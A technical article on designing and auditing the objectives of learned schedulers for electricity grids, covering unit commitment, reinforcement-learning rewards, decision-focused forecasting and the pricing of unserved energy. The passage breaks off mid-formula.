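# Designing and auditing the objectives of learned schedulers for electricity supply and demand

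## What a grid scheduler decides and how a learned one is trained

An electricity grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power stations have to produce, second by second, what customers are using plus what the lines lose as heat. Any mismatch immediately changes the frequency of an alternating-current grid. When demand exceeds supply, the difference comes from the few seconds' worth of energy held in the generators' spinning masses, so the machines slow down and the frequency drops below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. If the frequency falls far enough, automatic relays cut off customers in blocks to save the rest of the system, and generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. Control systems correct small mismatches within seconds, but only by using machines that are already running and can still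 adjust their output. A large steam unit may need many hours to start, so someone has to decide in advance which machines will be ready and how much power each will produce.

### The decisions, from the day ahead to real time

The operator first decides which generators to switch on, hours ahead and often the day before. This is called unit commitment. Starting a unit costs money, and once it is on it usually cannot run below some minimum output or stop again for several hours, so a choice made for six in the morning still limits the options at noon. Economic dispatch follows closer to real time, dividing demand among the units already on to minimize cost. If no other limits apply, the operator loads the cheapest unit fully, then the next cheapest, until supply meets demand.

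Optimal power flow is economic dispatch that accounts for the limits of the network. Power spreads over every available path according to physics, and a line that carries too much overheats, so the cheapest division of output may overload some lines. Voltages must also stay within bounds. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of the electric load in Texas, also requires its plans to withstand the loss of equipment. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes that calculation as slow enough to limit how many studies staff can run in real time.

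Operators also hold reserve, which is capacity the plan deliberately leaves unused. A 100 MW unit running at 80 MW can supply another 20 MW if another unit fails or the wind drops. Customers can also provide reserve by agreeing to reduce their use on request.

Batteries tie the hours together. If $e_t$ is the energy in the battery at the end of hour $t$, $c_t$ the energy that it draws from the grid and $d_t$ the energy that it returns, then

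$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \eta^{\mathrm{c}} c_t - \frac{d_t}{\eta^{\mathrm{d}}}, \qquad 0 \le e_t \le \overline{E},$$

where the two efficiencies $\eta$ account for losses and $\overline{E}$ is the battery's size. Energy sold at five o'clock is not there at seven. Flexible demand comes in two forms that a scheduler must keep apart. Shifted demand obeys bookkeeping much like a battery's: the charge that an electric car does not take in the evening it still has to take before morning. Cut demand is energy that the customer never receives.

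These problems differ in how hard they are to solve. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (Xu, Chu and Teng, 2025) classifies economic dispatch as a linear program, for which software quickly finds a provably best answer; unit commitment as a mixed-integer linear program, because on/off choices take whole values; and optimal power flow as nonlinear and nonconvex, so a search can settle on an answer that is better only than those near it. Operators would like to solve unit commitment and optimal power flow together. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (2024) addresses this combined problem; solving it could give a more accurate and reliable plan but takes much more computation. *Solving the Grid Optimization Competition Challenge 3 Problem* (Knueven, 2024) describes the problem as including voltages, line failures, minimum running times, and reserve from both generators and loads.

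### Unit commitment in symbols

Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, write out a version short enough to read in full. The benchmark comes from a competition run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, and represents the Irish system with 51 fuel-burning generators over 72 hourly steps. The scheduler minimises

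$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_{i}\big(C_i(p_{i,t}) + C_i^{\mathrm{su}} s_{i,t}\big) + \lambda^{\mathrm{uns}} E_t^{\mathrm{uns}} + \lambda^{\mathrm{sp}} E_t^{\mathrm{sp}}\Big].$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ (which appears in the limits below) is 1 if generator $i$ is on in hour $t$ and 0 if it is off. The indicator $s_{i,t}$ is 1 in an hour when the generator starts, $w_{i,t}$ is 1 in an hour when it stops, and $p_{i,t}$ is its output. $C_i$ is the cost of producing that output, including the cost of merely staying on, and $C_i^{\mathrm{su}}$ is the cost of a start. $E_t^{\mathrm{uns}}$ is unserved energy, $E_t^{\mathrm{sp}}$ is surplus energy that nobody can use, and each $\lambda$ is the price on a megawatt-hour of it. The limits are

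$$\sum_i p_{i,t} + E_t^{\mathrm{uns}} - E_t^{\mathrm{sp}} = \max(0, D_t^{\mathrm{net}})$$

$$u_{i,t}\,\underline{P}_i \le p_{i,t} \le u_{i,t}\,\overline{P}_i$$

$$s_{i,t} - w_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - u_{i,t-1}$$

$$p_{i,t} - p_{i,t-1} \le R_i^{\mathrm{up}} u_{i,t-1} + \max(R_i^{\mathrm{up}}, \underline{P}_i)\, s_{i,t}$$

$$\sum_{\tau=t-U_i+1}^{t} s_{i,\tau} \le u_{i,t}, \qquad \sum_{\tau=t-V_i+1}^{t} w_{i,\tau} \le 1 - u_{i,t}.$$

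The top line is the balance constraint, which requires output plus any shortage, minus any surplus, to equal net demand (demand minus wind and solar). The next keeps a unit between its minimum and maximum output when it is on and at zero when it is off. The third makes the start and stop indicators agree with the on/off status. The fourth is a ramp limit, which caps how fast output can rise from one hour to the next, with a separate ceiling in the hour a unit starts. A similar limit applies to falling output. The last pair, given here in the standard textbook form, requires a unit that started within the past $U_i$ hours to still be on and one that stopped within the past $V_i$ hours to still be off.

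Scheduling 51 generators hourly over 72 hours involves 3,672 on/off decisions, and the limits make these decisions depend on one another. Some of the units that cost the most to start, up to about $46,000, are cheap to run, so the best plan may keep such a unit running through a night of low demand to avoid a restart.

The balance equation includes unserved energy, so a plan can leave customers without power and still satisfy every limit. Only the price for unserved energy discourages this. This benchmark sets it at $12,533/MWh, compared with $500/MWh for surplus, and an operator who chose a different price would get different plans.

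The formulation is also simpler than an operator's real problem. It has no transmission lines, batteries, hydro plant or reserve requirement, and it treats demand, wind and solar as known in advance. *Operations Research Meets AI* (Tang, 2026) gives a broader definition, in which the operator decides when to charge and discharge storage as well as how much each generator produces. A reserve requirement $r_t$ would add the constraint $\sum_i (\overline{P}_i u_{i,t} - p_{i,t}) \ge r_t$, which means that the switched-on units must together have at least $r_t$ of unused capacity.

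Exact solvers handle such problems well. They return a plan and a bound on how much cheaper any other plan could be. But they must search again for every new forecast, and forecasts become more frequent as grids add wind and solar. A learned scheduler does most of the computation during training, weeks or months beforehand, and then produces a plan in seconds.

### Imitating a solver

The most direct way to train one is to copy the exact solver. Engineers run the solver on many past or simulated days, store each day's forecast with the plan that the solver found, and fit a model that predicts the plan from the forecast. For on/off decisions the usual training loss is cross-entropy,

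$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i,t}\Big[u^{*}_{i,t}\log q_{i,t}(\theta) + (1-u^{*}_{i,t})\log\big(1-q_{i,t}(\theta)\big)\Big],$$

where $u^{*}_{i,t}$ is the solver's decision, $q_{i,t}$ is the model's probability that the unit should be on, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

This expression contains no costs or prices. Fuel costs and the shortage price affect the model only through the solver's plans, and the loss measures disagreement with those plans. If the model's probabilities are the same, wrongly leaving a small unit off on a mild night adds as much to the loss as leaving it off in an hour when the system has no other supply available. An imitator's objective therefore comes partly from the written objective used to produce the solver's examples and partly from the loss, which weights every departure from those examples equally unless the designers reweight it.

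A model can copy most decisions correctly and still produce an unusable plan, because one wrong entry can break a minimum running time or leave the system short of supply. Pramita and O'Sullivan report that on the EPRI benchmark the raw predictions of a model by Za'ter and colleagues met all the limits in only 31.6% of cases. Repairing the predictions with rules and then starting a solver from the repaired plan raised this to 100%, at a median cost 0.07% above the benchmark solution. The competition's winners, Fritz and colleagues, used a classifier that fixes the decisions it predicts with high confidence and leaves the rest to the solver. This made solving 20.8 times faster on average, with a mean gap of 0.48% from the optimum. The solver cannot revise a decision that the classifier has fixed, so the solver's prices no longer affect that decision.

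The examples may also come from people. A team at the French company La Javaness is developing an assistant that learns from grid operators' past actions, and Dang's *The Evolution of Grid Operations* describes it from the developer's side. Such examples may reflect no written objective, only the operators' habits, good and bad.

### Training on a reward

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from a reward instead of copying existing plans. It proposes a decision, a simulator works out the consequences and returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. For unit commitment, the simulator usually contains a small solver. *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem* (de Mars, 2022) builds an environment from British data in which the simulator draws an outcome for demand and wind, solves the economic dispatch for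 the units the agent has switched on, and returns the negative of the operating cost as the reward.

The reward that Pramita and O'Sullivan use has the same core:

$$r_t = -\frac{F_t + S_t + \lambda^{\mathrm{uns}} E_t^{\mathrm{uns}} + \lambda^{\mathrm{sp}} E_t^{\mathrm{sp}} - B_t}{10^5}.$$

Here $F_t$ is fuel cost, $S_t$ is start-up cost, and $B_t$ is an optional baseline that depends only on the day and hour, so it doesn't change which plan is best. In the "clean" version, the reward matches the written objective term for term. Agents were also trained on a "shaped" version, with extra terms meant to guide learning. It charges $100 per unit-hour for units committed beyond 115% of net demand, and $500/MWh for having too much capacity switched on before demand falls. It raises the penalty for surplus from $500/MWh to $1,000 or $3,000/MWh. It also measures shortage from the capacity that is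 switched on rather than from what the units can deliver in that hour, so a unit too slow to reach full output is counted as if it had reached it.

Shaping of this kind can change which plan scores best unless it is "potential-based". In that form, the extra term at each step is the change in some function of the system's state from one step to the next, discounted in the same way as the reward, so these terms cancel over a whole episode.

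A reward need not contain money at all. For *RL2Grid*, a set of simulated control tasks, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, worked with the French and British system operators and the German operator 50Hertz. Their reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\mathrm{survive}} + \beta R_{\mathrm{overload}} + \eta R_{\mathrm{cost}},$$

which combines credit for each step that the grid stays up, a score for how far the lines are from overload, and a charge for redispatch and energy losses. The designers scale each part to a fixed range before weighting it. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ therefore set an exchange rate between money and keeping the lights on, although nobody has to write that rate down in dollars.

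Agents in this setting maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is therefore part of the objective. *RL2Grid* runs in five-minute steps, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a cost one day ahead would count for less than 6% as much as the same cost now. An agent trained this way would gain little from saving a battery's charge for the next evening.

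The reward, the discount and the simulator together determine a learned scheduler's objective, so the scheduler isn't penalized for anything the simulator leaves out. The training procedure also affects its behavior. Pramita and O'Sullivan found that the agents they trained from scratch kept about twice the optimal number of units on, and they attribute this largely to the random exploration built into training.

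Some designs give the agent only a supporting role. In de Mars's tree search, a trained policy discards the combinations of units to which it gives low probability, and a conventional search then picks the combination with the lowest expected operating cost from those that remain.

### Forecasting for a solver

Learning can also be limited to forecasting. A model predicts demand, wind or solar output, and an exact solver uses that prediction to compute the schedule. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, the solver picks the plan $z$ that minimises $f(z;\hat{y})$ subject to $g(z;\hat{y}) \le 0$, where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast. The objective $f$ is written out and anyone can read it, but both it and the constraints are evaluated using the learned forecast.

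The forecaster has a loss of its own, though. Engineers normally train it for accuracy, for instance on squared error, which treats a forecast 30 MW too high and one 30 MW too low as equally bad. On a grid they are not: the high forecast leaves a generator idling and the low one may leave customers without power. Objective-based forecasting replaces the accuracy loss with the cost of the plan that results,

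$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[f\big(z^{*}(\hat{y}_{\theta}(x));\,y\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is the information available beforehand, $z^{*}$ is the solver's plan for the forecast, and $y$ is what then happens. The cost includes any emergency measures that the plan makes necessary. To train on it, the procedure needs to know how the plan, or at least its cost, responds to a small change in the forecast. Researchers either differentiate through the optimisation or substitute a cheaper approximation of the cost.

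A forecaster trained this way will tend to err on the high side where shortage is expensive. An auditor who checked only forecast accuracy would count this as a defect, and one who checked only the solver's cost function would miss it, because part of the caution in the final plan now comes from the forecaster's loss. Xu and colleagues also cover a closer coupling, in which a learned model of grid stability acts as a limit inside the solver, so the model's mistakes change which plans the solver may consider.

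### Written objective, training reward and implied objective

When an engineer says that a scheduler "minimises cost", they could mean any of three things. The written objective is the set of costs, penalties and limits that the designers wrote down. The training reward is the number that training increased, or the loss that it decreased. The implied objective is the goal for which the scheduler's observed choices would be best.

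The shaped reward above deliberately differs from the written objective. A cross-entropy loss differs from it inherently, and a discount factor does so in a way that is easy to miss. The implied objective also differs from the reward, because training is imperfect. The data contain few emergencies, the model has limited capacity, and exploration favours plans that tolerate random mistakes. This difference would remain even if the reward matched the written objective exactly.

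The implied objective describes a scheduler's behaviour, not what the model represents internally. If a scheduler regularly spends $3,000 to avoid an expected 0.1 MWh of unserved energy, it acts as though a megawatt-hour of shortage costs at least $30,000, whatever figure its documentation gives. A range of objectives usually fits the same choices, so the inference gives bounds more often than a single number. The implied objective still matters more to customers than the documented one, because the scheduler's actual plans are what affect them.

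### What is in use

There is little public evidence of learned schedulers controlling a grid. In its August 2025 review, ERCOT describes two machine-learning tools in operation, which forecast battery charge and the consumption of large flexible loads from two hours to a week ahead. They run inside an internal analysis tool, and ERCOT does not present them as inputs to its dispatch software. A detector for faulty market prices was still in development. ERCOT lists learned optimal power flow only in a table of potential uses, and it calls the assessments there preliminary. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what such models do.

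PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, had dropped several machine-learning projects by late 2024. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, a forecaster of power exchanges with neighbouring grids that performed well in tests but had no dedicated staff to maintain it. The project closest to scheduling concerned emergency power cuts. After a storm in 2022 left PJM with 16 transmission outages at once, researchers combined an optimiser for the size of the cut with a clustering algorithm that proposes which local feeders to disconnect. Their tests succeeded, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before sending it out.

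For commitment itself, the closest thing to field use is a trial. Argonne National Laboratory's *Artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning*, an undated page, describes a learned aid that solves security-constrained unit commitment about 12 times faster than conventional methods. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, another large American grid operator, hosted successful tests of an early version. The laboratory is reporting on its own work and does not claim that the aid is in routine use.

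Elsewhere, the work is still research. In a March 2026 webinar, EPRI (2026) described it as an open question whether AI could speed up this class of calculation while keeping the results accurate, and its competition was meant to answer that question. A few months earlier, Tuohy (2025) wrote in *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* that the energy industry had good ideas for AI but a "generally low level of maturity and adoption". *RL2Grid* has operators among its authors, but its agents have acted only in simulation. The assistant that Dang describes, which proposes switching actions for operators to accept or reject, is also still under development.

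This evidence has gaps. The detailed operator accounts come from two American organisations, and the newer account is more than a year old. The evidence does not cover system operators in China, and includes little on Europe beyond a research benchmark and a developer's own essay. Dang relays a consultancy's claim that a system at Britain's National Grid ESO already optimises balancing in real time, but does not say what, if anything, that system learned. Companies that trade with batteries have commercial reasons to keep their scheduling software private. A learned scheduler may well be running a battery fleet, or part of a national grid, without appearing in any of these documents.

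### A three-generator example

An example with three generators and a single hour is small enough to work out by hand but still includes an expensive precaution, a rare event and two groups of customers.

| Generator | Maximum output | Running cost | Before the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | $20/MWh | On |
| B | 60 MW | $50/MWh | On |
| C | 40 MW, no minimum | $100/MWh | Not ready; costs $2,000 to have ready for the hour |

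Demand will be 150 MW with probability 99% and 190 MW with probability 1%. In the 190 MW case, 110 MW is in an area called North and 80 MW is in an area called South. The scheduler's only decision before demand is known is whether to ready C. The $2,000 cost of readying C is due whether or not it then produces anything, and C cannot help during the hour if it is not ready. Once demand is known, economic dispatch loads the available units from cheapest to most expensive. Any demand they cannot cover is unserved energy, at a stated shortage price of $10,000/MWh. The period lasts one hour, so each megawatt of shortfall throughout it is one megawatt-hour of unserved energy.

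## Writing reliability into the objective

In the three-generator example, an objective that includes only fuel and start-up costs would never justify readying C, because it puts no cost on the 1% chance of running short. The designer can include reliability as a limit that no plan may break, as a required amount of reserve, or as a price on unserved energy. These three methods can lead to opposite decisions given the same facts.

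### A limit, a reserve requirement or a price

A hard limit requires unserved energy to be zero in every case the plan has to cover. Nobody has to put a money value on an outage, and an auditor can check the limit without knowing any weights. But the limit ignores cost. It makes the scheduler ready generator C for $2,000, and would do so even for $2 million. It can also be impossible to meet. If demand could reach 210 MW, all three generators together would fall short, and a solver would return no plan when the operator most needed one.

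Designers therefore tend to treat the physical limits of machines as hard constraints and leave some slack in the demand balance. Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, do this for a small battery system by including a variable for the load that is cut in their real-time calculation, so that a solution always exists. A designer can also soften the demand balance by tolerating a small probability of shortage. With C off, the chance of running short is exactly 1%, so C can stay off if the tolerance is 1%, but the scheduler has to have it ready if the tolerance is 0.5%.

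A reserve requirement sets a minimum amount of spare capacity in megawatts. A and B can produce 160 MW between them, which leaves 10 MW spare at the usual demand of 150 MW. Any requirement up to 10 MW leaves C off, and any requirement above that, up to 50 MW, brings it in. Operators know this kind of rule well, and they can check a plan against it with simple arithmetic and no probabilities. But a requirement that stays the same from hour to hour doesn't reflect how likely a shortage is or how much a breach would matter. The reserve may also be unusable because it is in a unit that is too slow or behind a line that is already full. Research models often simplify further. In one experiment, Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, represents reserve by keeping the last 10% of each zone's thermal capacity out of the schedule, and describes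 this as a proxy for real reserve procurement.

Putting a price on unserved energy accounts for both the probability and the size of a shortage, and the scheduler can still produce a plan when some shortage is unavoidable. However, someone has to choose the price. An expected cost counts a 1% chance of losing 30 MWh the same as a certain loss of 0.3 MWh, so a designer who thinks the rare large loss is worse needs an extra term, such as conditional value at risk. A single price also treats a hospital and a swimming pool alike, so distinguishing them requires different prices for different customers.

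| Rule in the objective | Does the scheduler ready C? |
|---|---|
| No unserved energy at either demand level | Yes |
| Shortage allowed with probability up to 1% | No |
| 10 MW of reserve above 150 MW | No |
| 40 MW of reserve above 150 MW | Yes |
| Unserved energy priced at $10,000/MWh | Yes |
| Unserved energy priced at $1,000/MWh | No |

### Measuring unserved energy and pricing it

Planners use two main measures of how often and how badly a system falls short. Expected unserved energy (EUE) is the average number of megawatt-hours that customers do not receive. Loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the average number of hours in which there is any shortage. If $\pi_s$ is the probability of scenario $s$, then

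$$\mathrm{EUE}=\sum_{t}\sum_{s}\pi_s E^{\mathrm{uns}}_{t,s}, \qquad \mathrm{LOLE}=\sum_{t}\sum_{s}\pi_s\,\mathbf{1}\big[E^{\mathrm{uns}}_{t,s}>0\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Some planners count days with a shortage instead of hours, so a LOLE figure means little without its unit.

In the example, leaving C off gives an EUE of 0.3 MWh and a LOLE of 0.01 hours. If the shortfall were 3 MW instead of 30 MW, EUE would fall to 0.03 MWh but LOLE would stay the same. A scheduler scored only on LOLE therefore has no incentive to reduce the number of megawatts short when a shortage is unavoidable.

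The price multiplies EUE. In the 1% case demand is 190 MW and A and B supply 160 MW, so 30 MWh goes unserved. At $10,000/MWh that shortage costs $300,000 when it happens and $3,000 in expectation. Readying C costs $2,000 for certain, plus a 1% chance of running it for 30 MWh at $100/MWh, which adds $30. The expected total of $2,030 is less than $3,000, so readying C pays. At $1,000/MWh the expected shortage costs only $300 and C stays off. The two options cost the same when

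$$0.01\times 30\times \lambda^{\mathrm{uns}} = 2{,}000 + 0.01\times 30\times 100,$$

which gives a break-even price of about $6,767/MWh. A limit on EUE can have the same effect as a price. Capping it at 0.1 MWh makes the scheduler ready C, and so does any price above the break-even. The designer who chose the cap has accepted paying at least $6,767 for each megawatt-hour saved, perhaps without working the figure out.

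Official figures lie on both sides of that break-even. In Texas, the Public Utility Commission sets a ceiling on wholesale offers, and ERCOT has used the same number as the value of lost load when it prices scarce reserve. After the February 2021 blackouts, the commission lowered the ceiling from $9,000 to $5,000/MWh, effective January 2022. In 2024 the consultancy Brattle surveyed Texas customers for ERCOT and put the cost of an outage above $35,000/MWh. C would stay off if the objective valued lost load at the $5,000 ceiling, but would be ready if it used the survey estimate.

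Britain has a similar gap. Its balancing rules have priced disconnected demand at £6,000/MWh since November 2018, after three years at £3,000, under a change that the regulator Ofgem approved in 2015. A 2013 study for Ofgem and the government had estimated about £17,000/MWh for households and small firms at a winter peak. The government used the higher figure to decide how much capacity the country should have. One more megawatt of capacity saves one megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage, so it is worth buying as long as its yearly cost is below the shortage price times LOLE. With capacity at about £47,000 per megawatt-year, the two are equal at $47{,}000/17{,}000 \approx 2.8$ hours a year, which the government rounded to a standard of three. Regulators revise such numbers, so a designer should look up the one in force and check its purpose, because a ceiling that protects buyers from extreme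 bills is a poor estimate of what an outage costs.

The prices in research models usually have no such history. Saleptsis and colleagues charge €4/kWh (€4,000/MWh) for both cut load and wasted solar power. Taken literally, their objective treats wasting a kilowatt-hour of solar power as being as bad as leaving a customer a kilowatt-hour short.

### From the written objective to the training reward

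Reinforcement learning has its own way to separate limits from prices. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent maximises its expected reward while it keeps a separate running total, called the cost, below a set level $d$:

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

"Cost" here means a score for broken limits, not money. Keeping it separate from the reward prevents cheaper fuel from offsetting a broken limit. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine test environments built on this pattern, including one for unit commitment. The reward in that environment contains generation, start-up and shutdown costs, with penalties for unmet demand and missing reserve. The separate cost signal records breaches of ramp limits, minimum on and off times, and line limits. The reward therefore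 allows fuel savings to offset unmet demand, but not breaches of equipment limits. Another environment in the suite, which plans new power stations and lines, puts unmet demand in the cost signal instead.

An auditor should look at two features of this design. The limit applies to an average, so for any $d$ above zero an agent can commit severe violations on a few days and still comply. The unit commitment environment also repairs faulty actions before calculating the result, for example by enforcing minimum running times and clipping outputs to their allowed range. The agent's reward therefore depends partly on the repair code, and the same agent could produce quite different plans without the same repairs.

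An agent learns slowly from a penalty that comes only at the end of a long episode, so designers often add further terms. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) collects the reward functions of agents built for, or inspired by, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Most of these agents relieve overloaded lines by switching lines and rearranging the connections inside substations, not by scheduling generation, but the way their designers assembled the rewards also applies to schedulers.

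One of them, labelled D3QN-2020 in the survey, could also change generators' output. Its reward was

$$r = 30\,R_{\text{cost}} + 200\,R_{\text{overflow}} + 20\,R_{\text{distance}} + 3\,R_{\text{capacity}}.$$

The terms score the cost of redispatch and energy losses, how little the lines are overloaded, how close the network stays to its reference layout, and how much line capacity is free. The overload term has the largest weight, but the weights rank the terms by importance only if the terms vary over similar ranges. Suppose the overload term, with a weight of 200, differed by 0.01 between a good plan and a bad one, and the capacity term, with a weight of 3, differed by 1. The overload term would then change the reward by 2 and the capacity term by 3. An auditor therefore needs to know each term's typical spread as well as its weight.

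In the survey, penalties for grid collapse range from 0 to −300. The agent Binbinchen-2020 uses −300, along with +500 for finishing an episode, −10 for an illegal action, and a score at each ordinary five-minute step based on the most heavily loaded line. If $\rho$ is that line's load as a share of its limit, the score is $2-\rho$ when $\rho$ is below 0.95 and $2-2\rho$ otherwise. When that line is at half its limit, a step earns 1.5, so the collapse penalty equals the reward from 200 such steps, or less than 17 hours of operation. The agent also loses the rewards it would have earned after the collapse, so the total loss depends on when the collapse happens and on the discount factor. The score also drops abruptly from 1.05 to 0.10 when loading reaches 95%, so a tiny change there affects the score about as much as going from no load to just below 95%.

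A bonus meant to discourage needless switching can outweigh the rest of the reward. LJNAgent-2024 uses the same line score, which never exceeds 2, and adds 4 points for each step on which the agent does nothing. On a single step, leaving a line at 150% of its limit therefore earns 3 points, while an action that brings the worst line down to 50% earns 1.5. Only the effect on later steps can favour acting. An audit should start from the code. Some teams did not document their reward, and van der Sar and colleagues took it from the code where that was public.

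Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number does not change how it ranks plans. For example, Xu and Teng (2026), in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, scale operating cost by a factor of a million during training for numerical stability and still report results in dollars. A change of units can change the ranking, however, when the objective's terms scale differently. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, measure prices in thousands of rupees and add a squared forecast error, with a weight of 0.1 or 1, to a loss based on trading profit. In plain rupees, the profit term would grow a thousandfold and the squared error a millionfold, so with the same weight the squared error would count a thousand times as much relative to profit.

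Clipping the shortage penalty can lower the effective price of a shortage while the documented price stays the same. Suppose the designer of the three-generator scheduler caps the hourly penalty at $100,000 to keep training stable. A loss of 30 MWh at the documented $10,000/MWh should cost $300,000, but the agent is penalized only $100,000, or about $3,333/MWh. Its expected penalty for leaving C off falls from $3,000 to $1,000. Readying C costs $2,030, so the best policy under the training reward leaves C off.

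Saleptsis and colleagues clip the gradient, which is the direction and size of each training adjustment. They cap its size at 1, so a batch of days with severe shortages can change the model no more than a batch that just reaches the cap. They also begin with a warm-up on squared error, because a model with random starting values produces wild forecasts and unstable adjustments. The record of the objective should include this kind of training schedule along with the prices.

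### Training a forecaster on the cost of its errors

A designer can also leave the written objective in an exact solver and build the caution into the forecast. This is the objective-based forecasting described earlier, and most of the literature calls it decision-focused learning. A simple case shows which forecast such training should produce. Let demand $D$ be uncertain and let $q$ be the capacity prepared for it. Each megawatt-hour of shortage costs $a$ and each megawatt-hour of surplus costs $b$, so the expected cost is

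$$C(q)=a\,\mathbb{E}[\max(D-q,0)]+b\,\mathbb{E}[\max(q-D,0)].$$

Preparing one more megawatt saves $a$ if demand turns out above $q$ and wastes $b$ if it does not. At the best $q$ these balance:

$$a\,P(D>q)=b\,P(D\le q)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(D\le q^{*})=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The best forecast for this purpose is therefore a quantile, a level that demand stays below with a given probability. With a shortage penalty of $10,000 and a surplus penalty of $50, it is the 99.5% quantile. If the shortage penalty is only $500, it is the 90.9% quantile. If demand followed a bell curve with a mean of 150 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, the two forecasts would be about 176 MW and 163 MW. Training on squared error would push the forecast toward the mean, 150 MW, in both cases.

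The rule assumes that capacity can be bought in any amount at a constant price, but a generator has to be readied whole. Readying C costs $2,000 for 40 MW, or $50 per megawatt. With that as the surplus penalty, the quantile rule gives 190 MW once the shortage price passes $4,950/MWh, because $4{,}950/5{,}000$ is 99%. The true break-even price is $6,767/MWh, since the operator has to pay for all of C, uses only 30 MW of it, and also pays for fuel. Between those two prices, the quantile forecast would make the scheduler ready C even though doing so costs more than it saves on average. Decision-focused training can in principle take this into account, because its loss is calculated from the plan itself.

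Two studies from 2026 found that decision-focused training helped. Saleptsis and colleagues scheduled a battery beside solar panels and car chargers, using measured solar output from a test site in Milan and scaled data from a workplace car park. The scheduler fixed the battery's plan a day ahead and could later adjust only how much power it exchanged with the grid, how much solar power it wasted and how much load it cut. Over 64 test days with a 40 kW grid connection, decision-focused forecasts lowered cost by 3.78% compared with forecasts trained on squared error. With an 18 kW connection, the saving was 30.60%, and unserved energy fell from 279.4 to 33.5 kWh. The decision-focused forecasts were less accurate in both settings. With the 18 kW connection, the average error rose from 1.95 to 2.10 kW for load and from 0.47 to 0.74 kW for solar.

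The €875 saving comes from avoided penalties. At €4/kWh, the drop in unserved energy is worth about €983, so the remaining costs rose by roughly €108. How worthwhile that trade is depends on the €4/kWh penalty. With the larger connection, the decision-focused forecasts were cheaper on only 37.5% of days but still cheaper over the whole period.

Manoharan tested the idea on public data from two European grid models, with about 7,500 test hours each. Decision-focused training cut dispatch cost by 2.82% on a four-zone model of Germany, although a standard measure of forecast quality got 18.5% worse. On a nine-country model, the saving was 3.31%. Doubling renewable output raised the percentage saving to 5.19%, while doubling the shortage penalty from 80 to 160 cost units reduced it from 3.31% to 2.76%. The model covers single hours and has no on/off decisions, ramp limits or procured reserve.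 Manoharan contrasts the result with that of Zhou and colleagues, who reported savings of 0.80% to 2.02% with a dispatch model that included reserve and a second round of adjustments. One plausible reason is that a cautious forecast helps less when the plan has other protection.

Both comparisons test decision-focused learning against baselines that are easy to beat. The accuracy-trained battery plan had no reserve, and Manoharan's accuracy-trained forecasts used a fixed safety margin of one standard deviation, regardless of the penalties. An ordinary forecast at the quantile implied by the penalties would be a stronger baseline and is easy to build. Without that comparison on a given grid, we can't rule out that part of the reported gain comes simply from having a sensible margin.

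Mukherjee and Panda found that simple price forecasts earned a simulated battery more profit than decision-focused methods did on India's day-ahead market. Forecast errors in this setting reduce profit but leave nobody without power. Over 1,158 test days, an equal-weight average of three statistical price forecasts earned about 243,000 rupees per megawatt-year less than perfect foresight would have. The best of five decision-focused methods fell short by about 290,000. The difference between them is small, at 0.7% of the profit available with perfect foresight, but statistically clear, and more training did not close the gap. On 53 later days, the average still earned more than all five methods, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. Mukherjee and Panda disclose that earlier versions of the study had already used the whole main test period, so it was not a fresh test.

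In their analysis, training on profit also hardly corrects a forecast whose general level is too high. A battery that ends the day as full as it began buys and sells almost equal amounts, so adding the same sum $k$ to every hour's price changes its profit by only $-k(1-\eta)T$, where $\eta$ is the share of energy that survives a round trip and $T$ is the energy charged. In the first year, one method's forecasts averaged about 2,450 rupees/MWh too high with short training runs and about 430 with longer ones.

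The error cost money when the operator's software clipped forecasts to the market's legal price cap. Suppose the true prices are 5 and 10, the forecast prices are 7 and 14, the cap is 10, and trading costs 4. The raw forecast has a spread of 7, so the battery trades and earns 1. Clipping reduces the spread to 3, which is less than the trading cost, so the battery stays idle. The clipped forecast is more accurate by any usual measure but leads to a worse decision. A designer who trains a forecaster on the quality of the resulting decisions has to include every later processing step in the training loop, or at least test the whole chain.

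The label "decision-focused" does not guarantee that shortages count. Xu and Teng describe two versions. Their closed-loop version trains on the cost after redispatch, once true demand is known, so a forecast that leaves the system short pays for it. Their counterfactual version trains on

$$\big(f(\hat z)-f(z^{*})\big)^2,$$

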